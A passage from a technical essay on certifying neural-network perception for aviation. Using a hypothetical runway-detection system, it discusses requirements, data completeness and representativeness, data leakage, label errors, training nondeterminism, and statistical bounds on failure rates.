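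No such table exists for perception. For the runway system, engineers can measure the right answer, because a survey gives the runway's position and satellite navigation gives the aircraft's. They lack only a rule for getting that answer from the pixels. A pedestrian detector is harder to specify because people also have to decide what the right answer is, and they may disagree about a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a person sitting in an open car door. Researchers and regulators have several ways of dealing with the missing rule.

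The most common way to state requirements is to set performance thresholds on data. Ashmore and colleagues call this encoding requirements as performance criteria, which developers then check on a dataset not used for training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to base requirements on six characteristics of a trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the domain, its expected error, the level of confidence, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of the data. This checklist is useful, but the applicant still has to supply the values.

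The main objection to thresholds is that their meaning depends on the choice of test data. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 approaches, and the network fails in one approach in 1,000 on wet runways and one in 100,000 on dry ones. If 5% of the test approaches are on wet runways, the average failure rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the network passes, although its failure rate on wet runways is ten times the limit. The usual reply is to set a threshold for each important condition. FAA guidance supports this to some extent, since a safety analysis should usually assume that the aircraft will meet the weather it was designed for, instead of lowering the estimated risk because that weather is rare. But separate thresholds require much more data, and they can't cover a condition that nobody has listed.

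Another approach is to specify partial properties that must always hold but don't define a runway. For example, making every pixel 1% brighter should not move the reported position by more than a metre. An aircraft flying at 70 knots covers only about 3.6 metres between two consecutive images, so if the reported position jumps by 50 metres, at least one of the two reports is wrong. However, a useless network can satisfy such properties. One that reports the same position for every image passes both checks. Supporters can reply that the properties are meant to supplement tests, and that a proof can cover every image in a defined set, including images that nobody has taken. This seems right to me, but it means the properties can only add to a threshold, not replace it.

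With a human baseline, the team doesn't have to describe the runway and instead requires the network to do at least as well as trained pilots who see the same images. This is easy to explain to the public, but a network and a pilot with the same average accuracy can make very different errors. A pilot may misjudge the distance in haze, while a network may choose the taxiway on a clear day. Borg and colleagues noted in 2018 that the best networks had matched human accuracy in classifying images, yet would inevitably fail on some new inputs, and that nobody could analyse when. There is also no accepted figure for how often pilots make such mistakes, and measuring a rate near 10⁻⁴ would take as much testing for pilots as for the network. The baseline works better for single images. If most pilots can find the runway in a misty image, the team can require the network to find it too, which gives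 them a reasoned way to decide how thick the mist should be in a robustness test.

Finally, the team can treat the labelled examples as the specification. Aravantinos and Diehl partly do this in their proposal to replace low-level requirements with training data. However, many different functions fit the same examples. If every runway in the images has a white centreline, a network that finds white lines fits them as well as one that finds runways. A wrong label also becomes a wrong requirement. Teams can reduce these problems by writing labelling rules, for instance that a closed runway marked with a large X does not count as a runway, and by having independent reviewers apply them. The rules are a specification in ordinary language that people can examine and dispute, but they cover only the cases the team thought of.

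The threshold per approach should be the main requirement for the runway system, because it is the only option here whose pass criterion follows from the hazard. Formal properties can then rule out particular errors, pilots can help set the difficulty of the test images, and labelling rules can settle doubtful cases. Aviation authorities already accept the calculation from hazard to failure rate for conventional equipment, so it is close to a reference method. Describing the operating domain is not close to one, because two competent teams can still list different parameters and arrive at different failure rates for the same network.

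## Preparing the data and training the model

The team building the runway system now needs images that match the description of the operating domain. Suppose it flies 200 approaches with a camera on board and records 1,000 images on each, or 200,000 in total.

### Collecting and labelling images

Reusing somebody else's dataset would be cheaper, but Ashmore and colleagues warn that an attacker may have planted a backdoor in it by adding doctored examples that make the network misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen. In 2019 they considered detecting backdoors an unsolved problem and advised taking data only from trustworthy sources. They also want the data to include system faults that could affect the network's inputs, such as a cracked lens, but ordinary flights will produce few images with such faults.

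Each image also needs a label, which here is the outline of the runway. A computer can draw the outline from the runway's surveyed position, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction. But at four kilometres, an error of half a degree in the camera's direction moves the outline sideways by 35 metres, almost twice the width of the narrowest runway in the domain. People can correct the outlines by hand, although they may disagree about details such as whether to include the paved strip before the threshold. If a second person labels a sample of the images independently, the differences show how accurate the labels are. On an 18-metre runway, a position error of more than nine metres is dangerous, so labels that differ by five metres are too rough to test the requirement.

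EASA's data objectives then call for checking whether the dataset is complete and representative. A complete dataset contains every relevant combination of conditions, and a representative one contains them in the right proportions. If one real approach in five ends on a wet runway, a large dataset with a single wet-runway image includes the condition, but not in the right proportion. A dataset of 10,000 typical approaches may be representative but incomplete because it includes no narrow runway in haze at dusk. Ashmore and colleagues use "complete" for both properties.

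### Measuring completeness

Suppose the team reduces the domain to six parameters with four levels each, such as four ranges of distance and four of visibility, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are only 240 pairs of values. Each image contains 15 of them. The team therefore needs at least 16 images to cover all the pairs, and about 20 are enough if it can choose them freely. To have 100 images for each of the 4,096 full combinations, it would need 409,600 images, twice as many as it has.

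Pairwise coverage takes few images, but some failures need three conditions at once. A network might cope with any two of haze, a wet runway and long range, but fail when all three occur together. There are 1,280 such triples of values, and 20 images contain at most 400 of them. A well-designed set of 64 images contains them all, so a team that can simulate its images has little reason to stop at pairs. Covering every triple is harder with real images, because the team can't choose the weather.

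*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest version of this idea, requiring at least one data point in every combination. The paper applies it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing height difference into 100 ranges, vertical speed into 32 and time to closest approach into 60 gives 192,000 combinations.

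They then removed the combinations that seemed irrelevant. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 533 feet in ten seconds. A near collision means passing within 100 feet, so aircraft more than 633 feet apart in height cannot have one in that time. The team also dropped encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. Nearly two million rows of simulation data covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations came from earlier experiments with other aims, but it shows that a large dataset can still be far from complete. The method also lists the missing combinations, which the team can simulate.

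The speed limit is a sound reason for removing combinations because it holds whatever the network advises. Dropping encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is riskier. If the pilot is 500 feet below the other aircraft and descending, a wrong instruction to climb could bring the two level in about ten seconds. Stefani and colleagues treat such encounters as non-critical, but that is true only if the network gives the right advice, which the tests have to establish. They acknowledge that filling a box shows only that the network has run there, not that it behaved correctly.

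### Measuring representativeness

To judge proportions, the team first needs a target distribution, ideally from records of real flights. It can then calculate how far the data are from the target. Suppose 20% of real approaches end on wet runways but only 5% of those in the dataset do. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes each condition's target share, multiplies it by the logarithm of the target share divided by the observed share, and adds the results:

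0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) = 0.14.

Another measure, Cramér's V, squares each difference between the shares, divides it by the target share, adds the results and takes the square root:

√(0.15²/0.2 + 0.15²/0.8) = 0.375.

Both measures are zero when the shares match exactly. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose grades for them in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. On their scales, a KL divergence of 0.14 is "good" and a V of 0.375 is "poor", so the same fourfold shortage of wet runways gets two different grades. They want both measures to be within tolerance, which would catch this case. However, they describe the grades as engineering guidance, and EASA sets no thresholds of its own.

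EASA names the chi-squared test as a possible method, which checks whether chance alone could explain the difference between the data and the target. With a large dataset, even a negligible difference can fail the test. If 20.1% of the images show wet runways instead of 20%, a dataset of 10,000 images passes easily, but one of two million fails. Stefani and colleagues had this problem with 1.97 million rows of data, where the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that samples are independent, but successive rows from one encounter are not.

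Their results for height difference show why completeness and representativeness need separate checks. The data filled about 90% of the 100 ranges, but most points lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was much broader. The KL divergence was 1.04, a clear "fail", although V was 0.17, or "good". The empty ranges explain part of this discrepancy. KL becomes infinite if a range that should contain data has none, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty range a probability of one in a million. An empty range that should hold 1% of the data then adds about 0.09 to the divergence, but would add 0.16 if the constant were one in a billion. Two laboratories could therefore get different results from the same data unless they use the same constant.

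The target may also be wrong. Stefani and colleagues used expert judgement to choose a broad bell curve, but acknowledge that real encounters concentrate near small height differences. They also check one parameter at a time, so a dataset with the right shares of wet runways and dusk scenes could pass with no examples of wet runways at dusk.

Expert review can fill some of these gaps. A pilot who looks through a few hundred images may notice that none shows a runway with roadworks beside it, even though nobody listed roadworks as a parameter. But no pilot will look through 200,000 images, and this kind of review is hard to repeat because another pilot might notice something else.

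Completeness and representativeness also conflict, because a complete dataset needs a larger share of rare conditions than occurs in reality. Suppose haze affects 1% of real approaches but half of those in the test set, and the network fails in 1% of hazy approaches and 0.1% of clear ones. The failure rate on the test set is 0.55%. Weighting the two results by how often each condition occurs in reality gives 0.109%. With this weighting, the team can use one test set for both purposes, but only if the team knows how common haze is.

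### What MLEAP found

EASA's MLEAP project tried many of the available methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables with a neural network. The MLEAP Consortium published the *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024.

| Subject | What the project tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech | Some useful information for tables and images, none for speech; no method was enough alone |
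| Generalisation | Mathematical bounds on small examples, then on the aviation tasks | Precise for moderately sized networks, inconclusive for deep ones |
| Robustness | Statistical tests, formal proofs and human assessment | Best in combination; most proof tools were still academic and mainly covered small regions of the input space |

The results on data quality are the most discouraging. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and no method it tested could isolate even a few. A poor score might therefore mean missing weather conditions, bad labels or something else, and an expert has to work out which. Almost no tools existed for measuring either property directly, so the project relied on general measures such as entropy or the similarity between samples. Better software would only partly solve the problem, because an objective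 measurement requires knowing exactly what occurs in the real world and how often. The project also tried two ways of rebalancing the ACAS Xu data, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

Little seems to have changed in the more than two years since these findings. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues still described how to demonstrate sufficient coverage in practice as largely unresolved. Counting combinations is the closest thing to a reference method here because two teams that use the same boxes will get the same number, but each developer still chooses the size of the boxes.

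### Filling gaps with synthetic images

If 200 flights did not include a hazy dusk, a simulator can produce one. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built *LARD*, a public dataset for runway detection, mainly from Google Earth views, and added a smaller set of images from real landings. Google Earth makes it easy to vary the distance and angle of approach, but realistic rain or glare is harder to produce.

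Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem how to show that synthetic data reflect the real domain and not the quirks of a simulator. One check is to recreate the real approaches in the simulator and compare the network's answers on each. Suppose the network misses the runway in 12 of the 200 real approaches and in 12 of the simulated ones, but only two approaches are in both groups. The simulator then gives the right failure rate without reproducing what causes the failures, so nobody should trust it to predict failures in new conditions. The check works only for conditions that the team has met in flight, and the team wants the simulator mostly for other conditions.

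Synthetic images are safer for training than for testing. A test on real images should reveal whether unrealistic training images have harmed the network. But if the test images are unrealistic, the score may be wrong, and later development steps may not reveal the error. The team should therefore keep as many real images as it can for the final test.

### Two errors that distort the test score

The team now splits the images into training, validation and test sets. Successive images are only a tenth of a second apart. If the team randomly assigns 80% of the images to training, about 96% of the rest will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network can then do well on the validation and test sets by recognising flights it was trained on.

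Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues measured the same mistake on brain scans in *Effect of Data Leakage in Brain MRI Classification Using 2D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). A scan consists of many similar slices, much as a flight consists of many similar images. In one experiment, they assigned diagnoses at random, so there was nothing to learn. The networks still scored about 96% when slices from one brain could be in both the training and test sets, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when each brain was in only one set.

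This error is a form of data leakage. It usually shows up as a test score almost as good as the training score, followed by a sharp drop in performance on the first flight to a new airport. The team can prevent it by keeping all the images from one flight in the same set. If the system must work at airports that are not in the data, the team should also keep all the flights to one airport in one set. Leakage can also come from information that will not be available in operation. Ashmore and colleagues cite patient identifiers that happen to reveal who already has a diagnosis. In the runway images, a caption with the airport's name could have the same effect.

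The other error is a wrong label in the test set. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at least 6% were wrong. Even a much lower rate of wrong labels would ruin the runway test. A network that just meets the limit of one dangerous error in 10,000 approaches should make about three in a test of 30,000. If just 0.1% of those approaches are badly mislabelled, the wrong labels add about 30 false failures.

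When a label is wrong, the network often predicts the same position with high confidence in image after image while the label disagrees. A team that rechecks only such failures biases its test results, because it removes the label errors that count against the network and leaves those that count in its favour. For example, if the survey of one airport is off by 15 metres and the team uses it to label both training and test images, the network learns the wrong position and passes every test there. To find errors like this, the team also has to recheck a sample of the passes, preferably against another survey.

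### Why two training runs differ

Training a network twice on the same data normally produces two different networks. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. The team can repeat these choices by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The hardware can still cause differences, because computers round the result of every addition, and the rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order may change from run to run. These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over millions of training steps.

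For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set, but more than two percentage points on pixelated versions of the images. Similarly, networks that detect eye disease performed alike on familiar cameras but varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data. They called the problem underspecification because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks the procedure will produce. The networks they studied are now old, but this explanation does not depend on a particular design.

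More recent work has shown that at least the hardware differences are avoidable. Horace He and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the same question 1,000 times to a large language model with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depended on how many other requests the computer was handling. After they rewrote the calculations to use a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. They studied a trained model, but the same rounding affects training.

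Repeating a training run exactly is useful for audits and for finding bugs. It does not solve underspecification, because a fixed seed reproduces only one network and does not show what other seeds would have produced. To check for underspecification, the team should train perhaps ten networks with different seeds and compare them in haze, on wet runways and with a dirty lens. If the networks differ widely, the data do not determine how the network behaves in those conditions, and the team should add images or requirements.

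If the team uses test results to choose among the ten networks, it will probably underestimate the failure rate of the one it picks. Suppose each network's true failure rate is one in 1,000 approaches, and the team tests them all on 10,000 approaches. It should see about ten failures per network, but the counts will vary by chance. If the errors are independent, the best network will show only about five failures and look twice as safe as it is. The team should instead choose on the validation set and run only the chosen network on the test set, which gives evidence for that network's exact weights and no others.

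### Records and tools

To make a training run repeatable, the team has to record the exact versions of the images, labels and code, the list of images in each set, the training settings, the random seed, the software libraries and the hardware. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, reveals any later change to the data. Ashmore and colleagues note that conventional configuration management may not work well for very large, non-text datasets. The team should also keep the results of abandoned runs and a log of every use of the test set, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether the reported network was the only one tested or the best of fifty. If somebody discovers a faulty survey years later, the team can use these records to find which networks were trained on its data.

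Software tools can introduce errors too. In aviation, developers must qualify a tool (show that it works reliably) if they rely on its output without checking it. EASA applies this principle to AI-based tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but otherwise the rigour of qualification should match the risk. The same reasoning suggests that machine learning developers should concentrate on qualifying the programs that split the data and calculate the score. A bug in the training software will often produce a worse network, which a good test can detect, but a bug in these programs corrupts the test itself. For example, if the scoring program skips every image in which the network finds no runway, a network that misses half the runways could still get a perfect score. These programs are also usually much smaller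 than the training software, so qualifying them should cost less.

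## Estimating how often the network will fail

The team has frozen the weights of its runway network and now has to show that the network makes a dangerous error in at most one approach in 10,000. The team could measure the error rate directly by running the network on new approaches and counting the errors. This is feasible for the runway system, although it takes far more than the 200 approaches the team has flown. For the strictest aviation limits, this test would take too long to be practical.

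### Counting approaches without a failure

Suppose every approach has the same probability p of a dangerous error, regardless of what happened on the others. The probability of n approaches without a dangerous error is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. The team needs n to be large enough that a network with an error rate of p or higher would have at most a 5% chance of completing all n without one. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So if the network completes about 3/p approaches without a dangerous error, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its rate of such errors is below p.

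For p = 10⁻⁴, this means about 30,000 approaches. One aircraft flying 20 approaches a day would need four years, and ten aircraft would need five months. Even if the team had kept all 200 existing approaches out of training, they would only show that the failure rate is below 1.5%. The 46 successful approaches that Luettig and colleagues describe for low-visibility landings would only show that it is below about 6%, so that route to approval also has to rely on engineers' existing knowledge of such approaches.

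If pilots relied on the runway system in fog, the limit would be 10⁻⁶ and the test would take three million approaches. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion approaches, which would take one aircraft roughly 410,000 years. EASA's exclusion of Levels A and B therefore rules out the functions that are hardest to test directly.

A network that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so the team needs a network considerably better than required. The team can improve its chances of passing by running a longer test that allows a few failures. The table uses the exact binomial bound, which adds up the probabilities of each number of failures from zero to the number allowed.

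| Failures allowed | Approaches needed for 10⁻⁴ | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400 approaches, a network exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

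If the team retrains the network after a failure, the count goes back to zero, because the new weights have no test record. Conventional software has a similar problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without a failure.

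### Why 600 images are not 600 tests

Successive images from an approach look almost alike, so errors usually come in runs, and the images can't be counted as separate tests. One minute of an approach yields 600 images, so the team could collect the required 30,000 in three days from 50 one-minute recordings. But 50 approaches without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 6% per approach, which is about 600 times weaker than the claim the team needs.

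Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. For 600 images, it is 600/(1 + 599ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two images from the same approach. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 600 images give about as much information as ten independent ones, and with 0.5 they give as much as two.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, the environment can become steadily harder, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. Drift is the obvious problem for the runway network, since a confusing taxiway stays in view for the aircraft's whole approach.

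Whole approaches can depend on each other too. Suppose the network fails at 1% of airports because of something in the local scenery. A test at five airports has a 95% chance of missing all of the bad ones, however many approaches the team flies. The 3/p rule is correct only if the team draws its approaches at random from those the system will fly, which a test fleet based at one airfield doesn't do.

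### Generalisation bounds

Since flying 30,000 approaches is expensive, it would be convenient to calculate a guarantee from data the team already has. A generalisation bound limits how far the error rate in operation can exceed the error rate on a dataset. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, gives this margin for n held-out tests, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails:

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

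With 30,000 tests and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points. If none of the tests fail, it therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.7%, while the exact binomial bound is 0.01%. Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for a network that is wrong half the time, when results vary most. This is much wider than necessary when failures are rare, because results then vary much less. Bounding the failure rate at 10⁻⁴ with Hoeffding's inequality would take 150 million tests, so there is no good reason to use it for rare failures when the exact bound is available.

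Both calculations assume that the team chose the network before looking at the test data. They don't work on the training data, because training has searched a huge set of possible networks for one that fits those data well. A bound based on training data has to hold for all the possible networks at once.

The finite-class bound does this by counting them. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 different versions of it. If Hoeffding's inequality has some small chance of failing for each version, the chance that it fails for at least one is no more than the sum of all those chances. To keep this sum below δ, the margin has to grow to

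√[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)],

where M is the number of versions and N is the number of training samples. Here ln M is about 22 million. With 100,000 samples, the margin is √111, or about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound says nothing at all. It would start to say something at about 11 million samples, and a margin of one percentage point would take 110 billion. The VC bound that EASA uses to illustrate objective LM-04 has the same weakness for large networks.

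PAC-Bayes bounds are the most promising alternative. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior. Training then produces a second distribution, concentrated on weights that work well. The bound adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two distributions. A network with a million weights can therefore get a useful bound if training has changed the distribution only a little. According to *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), a main reason for the interest in this method is that it can produce non-vacuous bounds.

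How useful such a bound is depends on the size of the target. In one of its sharper forms, for a network with no errors on N training samples, the failure rate is below approximately

[KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

Suppose the divergence is 5,000 and N is 100,000. The bound is then about 5%, which is much better than a margin of 10.5 but still 500 times the runway limit. If the divergence were zero, meaning that training had changed nothing, the bound would be about 9.4/N, compared with 3/N from a held-out test. At least in this form, PAC-Bayes can't give as tight a bound as a direct test with the same number of samples. Its advantage is that it can also use the training samples.

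The samples must also be independent, so the team has at most 200, one per approach. And the standard guarantee applies to a network that draws new random weights from the trained distribution each time it runs, but an aircraft would carry one fixed set of weights. Researchers are still trying to tighten these bounds. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halving its output weights leaves the network's answers unchanged but can change the divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether this kind of rescaling can tighten the bounds. MLEAP found the bounds it tried inconclusive for deep networks, and an improvement from 5% to 1% would not change the decision about the runway system.

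### The limits of testing

Verifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by testing was an impossible task for ordinary software long before anyone proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with that probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test that runs until the first failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

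They also examined reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will become as developers find and fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If this trend continued, meeting the mission requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where each further improvement in reliability took proportionally more testing. They did not consider the requirement absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

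Both papers are more than thirty years old, and computers have become much faster. If a simulator can run one approach per second, 30,000 approaches take about eight hours and three billion take a year on about 100 computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have removed part of the problem. But other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that checks each answer is correct. For a camera network, the largest doubt is probably whether simulated runways cause the same errors as real ones, which a year of simulation can't settle.

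Littlewood and Strigini also object to being cited for a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can show. They never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. For the runway system, a determined company could demonstrate 10⁻⁴.

At this level the failure-free test is close to a reference method. It has a written procedure and clear conditions, and its pass criterion is derived directly from the hazard, but it has only partial official acceptance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, although another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014)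 thinks that standards are unlikely to make such measurements an explicit objective, because they are impractical for some systems. Developers who do no more than follow a standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of 3/p does not use anything the team knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the results, but few people can justify a complete distribution for a new network. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic distribution that agrees with them.

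Suppose earlier evidence makes the assessor 75% confident that the runway network's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ or better. The most pessimistic distribution puts this 75% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 25% just above 10⁻⁴, the unacceptable rate at which the network is most likely to pass the test. After about 20,500 approaches without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is 10⁻⁴ or better. With a prior confidence of 90%, 8,300 approaches are enough. With 50%, the team needs 32,700, which is more than the simple rule requires.

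The saving depends entirely on the prior, and it does little for extreme targets. Multiplying both rates by 10⁻⁵, so that the limit is 10⁻⁹, still leaves about two billion approaches. Littlewood and Strigini make the same objection with another example. After only 1,000 hours of testing, an assessor can believe that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed it beforehand. A good record with earlier projects doesn't justify such a belief. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method, and it then succeeds ten times out of ten, the expected probability of an eleventh success is 11/12.

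Conservative inference can also account for doubts about independence. Salako and Zhao used the same numbers as above, a prior confidence of 75% in 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 10⁻⁴, but allowed for correlation between successive results. Confidence first rose with each success, then fell as the successes continued. A very long run without failures can mean that the software is good, but it can also mean that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. This problem disappears if the software might be completely free of faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a camera network.

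A failure sets an assessment back further in this framework than in the binomial table. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10¹³ further successes to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it.

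If the assessor has to allow that a good monitor might never intervene needlessly, a single needless intervention permanently destroys confidence in the monitor. The most pessimistic reading is that the monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes can refute it. These are worst-case results, but they are a good reason to record the kind of each error the network made as well as the total number of errors.

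### Testing as the system will operate

Every estimate so far assumes that the test approaches resemble real ones. Reliability engineers make this precise with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. A test follows the profile if each input is as likely to appear in the test as in use. For the runway system, the profile would give the share of approaches for each combination of airport type, weather and time of day.

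A profile also gives the share of operation spent in each condition, which can be used to weight the test results, but weighting doesn't remove the uncertainty about rare conditions. If only 300 of the 30,000 test approaches are in haze and the network has no failures in them, the test supports only the claim that its failure rate in haze is below 1%.

Importance sampling deals with this by testing rare conditions more often than they occur, usually in simulation, and then correcting the estimate. Suppose haze occurs in 1% of approaches, the network fails in 0.5% of those, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵. In 30,000 ordinary simulated approaches, the team would expect 1.5 failures, too few for a good estimate. If half the simulated approaches are hazy, it would expect 75 failures. Each is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra haze, which gives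 an estimate of 75 × 0.02/30,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The typical random error falls from about 80% of the estimate to about 12%.

The correction is accurate only if the profile is. If haze occurs in 3% of approaches, the estimate is three times too low, and running more simulations will make it more precise without fixing the error. The method also needs somebody to guess where the failures are. If the network fails at dusk, sampling more haze at noon won't help. Salako and Muhammad point out that importance sampling and similar methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed information, which assessors often lack.

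### The proposal in "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning statistical testing into a certificate that regulators could require for AI systems in general. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer must then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the failure probability is below the limit. Neither tool needs access to the weights.

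RoMA repeatedly adds random disturbances to one image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA averages the results over many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

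The proposal's main strength is that someone other than the developer sets the limit, publicly and before the test. Most frameworks in this field lack this. The statistics are much weaker. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measurements from such a system. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence. For this limit, the required sample is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the network never fails. At a thousand images per second, one computer would take 73 million years to process them. Using the exact binomial bound instead would require about 4.6 billion independent pass-or-fail tests.

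RoMA calculates the probability of rare failures from a normal curve instead of counting them, so its estimate depends on the rare cases following that curve. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, but 1,000 random samples rarely include anything beyond four. Suppose one disturbance in a million triggers a different kind of error. A sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including one, so the normal curve would still fit and the calculated probability could be a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss a narrow region of failures.

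In the reported tests, RoMA also agreed with exact calculations to within 1% on small collision-avoidance networks and to within 0.17 percentage points on text. That is good accuracy for estimating a robustness of 94%, but a difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the proposed limit.

Another weakness is that gRoMA starts only from images the network classifies correctly. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could still get an excellent score, because the calculation leaves those pedestrians out. The limit is also set per hour, while the tools measure a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how errors cluster.

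The most important assumption is that operation will resemble the test. Levy and Perl say that the certificate becomes invalid if conditions move outside the agreed range, and suggest a runtime monitor that detects this and triggers a fallback. This can work for new conditions, but not when familiar ones become more common. Suppose 5% of the runway team's test approaches end on wet runways and the network just meets its limit of 10⁻⁴. If all its failures are on wet runways, its failure rate there is 2 × 10⁻³. An operator in a rainier region, where 20% of approaches end on wet runways, would have a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the limit. Every image would still be inside the operating domain, so a monitor that checks images one at a time wouldn't detect the change. To notice it, the operator would have to count how often each condition occurs over many flights and compare the results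 with the profile used in the test.

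## Searching for failures by testing

To find the network's weaknesses, the runway team looks for the inputs most likely to make it fail. A single failure can show which images the training data lack or which condition the operating domain should exclude. But 40 failures in 500 such tests do not mean that the network fails in 8% of real approaches, because the team chose inputs likely to cause failures. Estimating a failure rate requires test approaches that resemble real ones, and the network will handle most of those easily.

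### Neuron coverage

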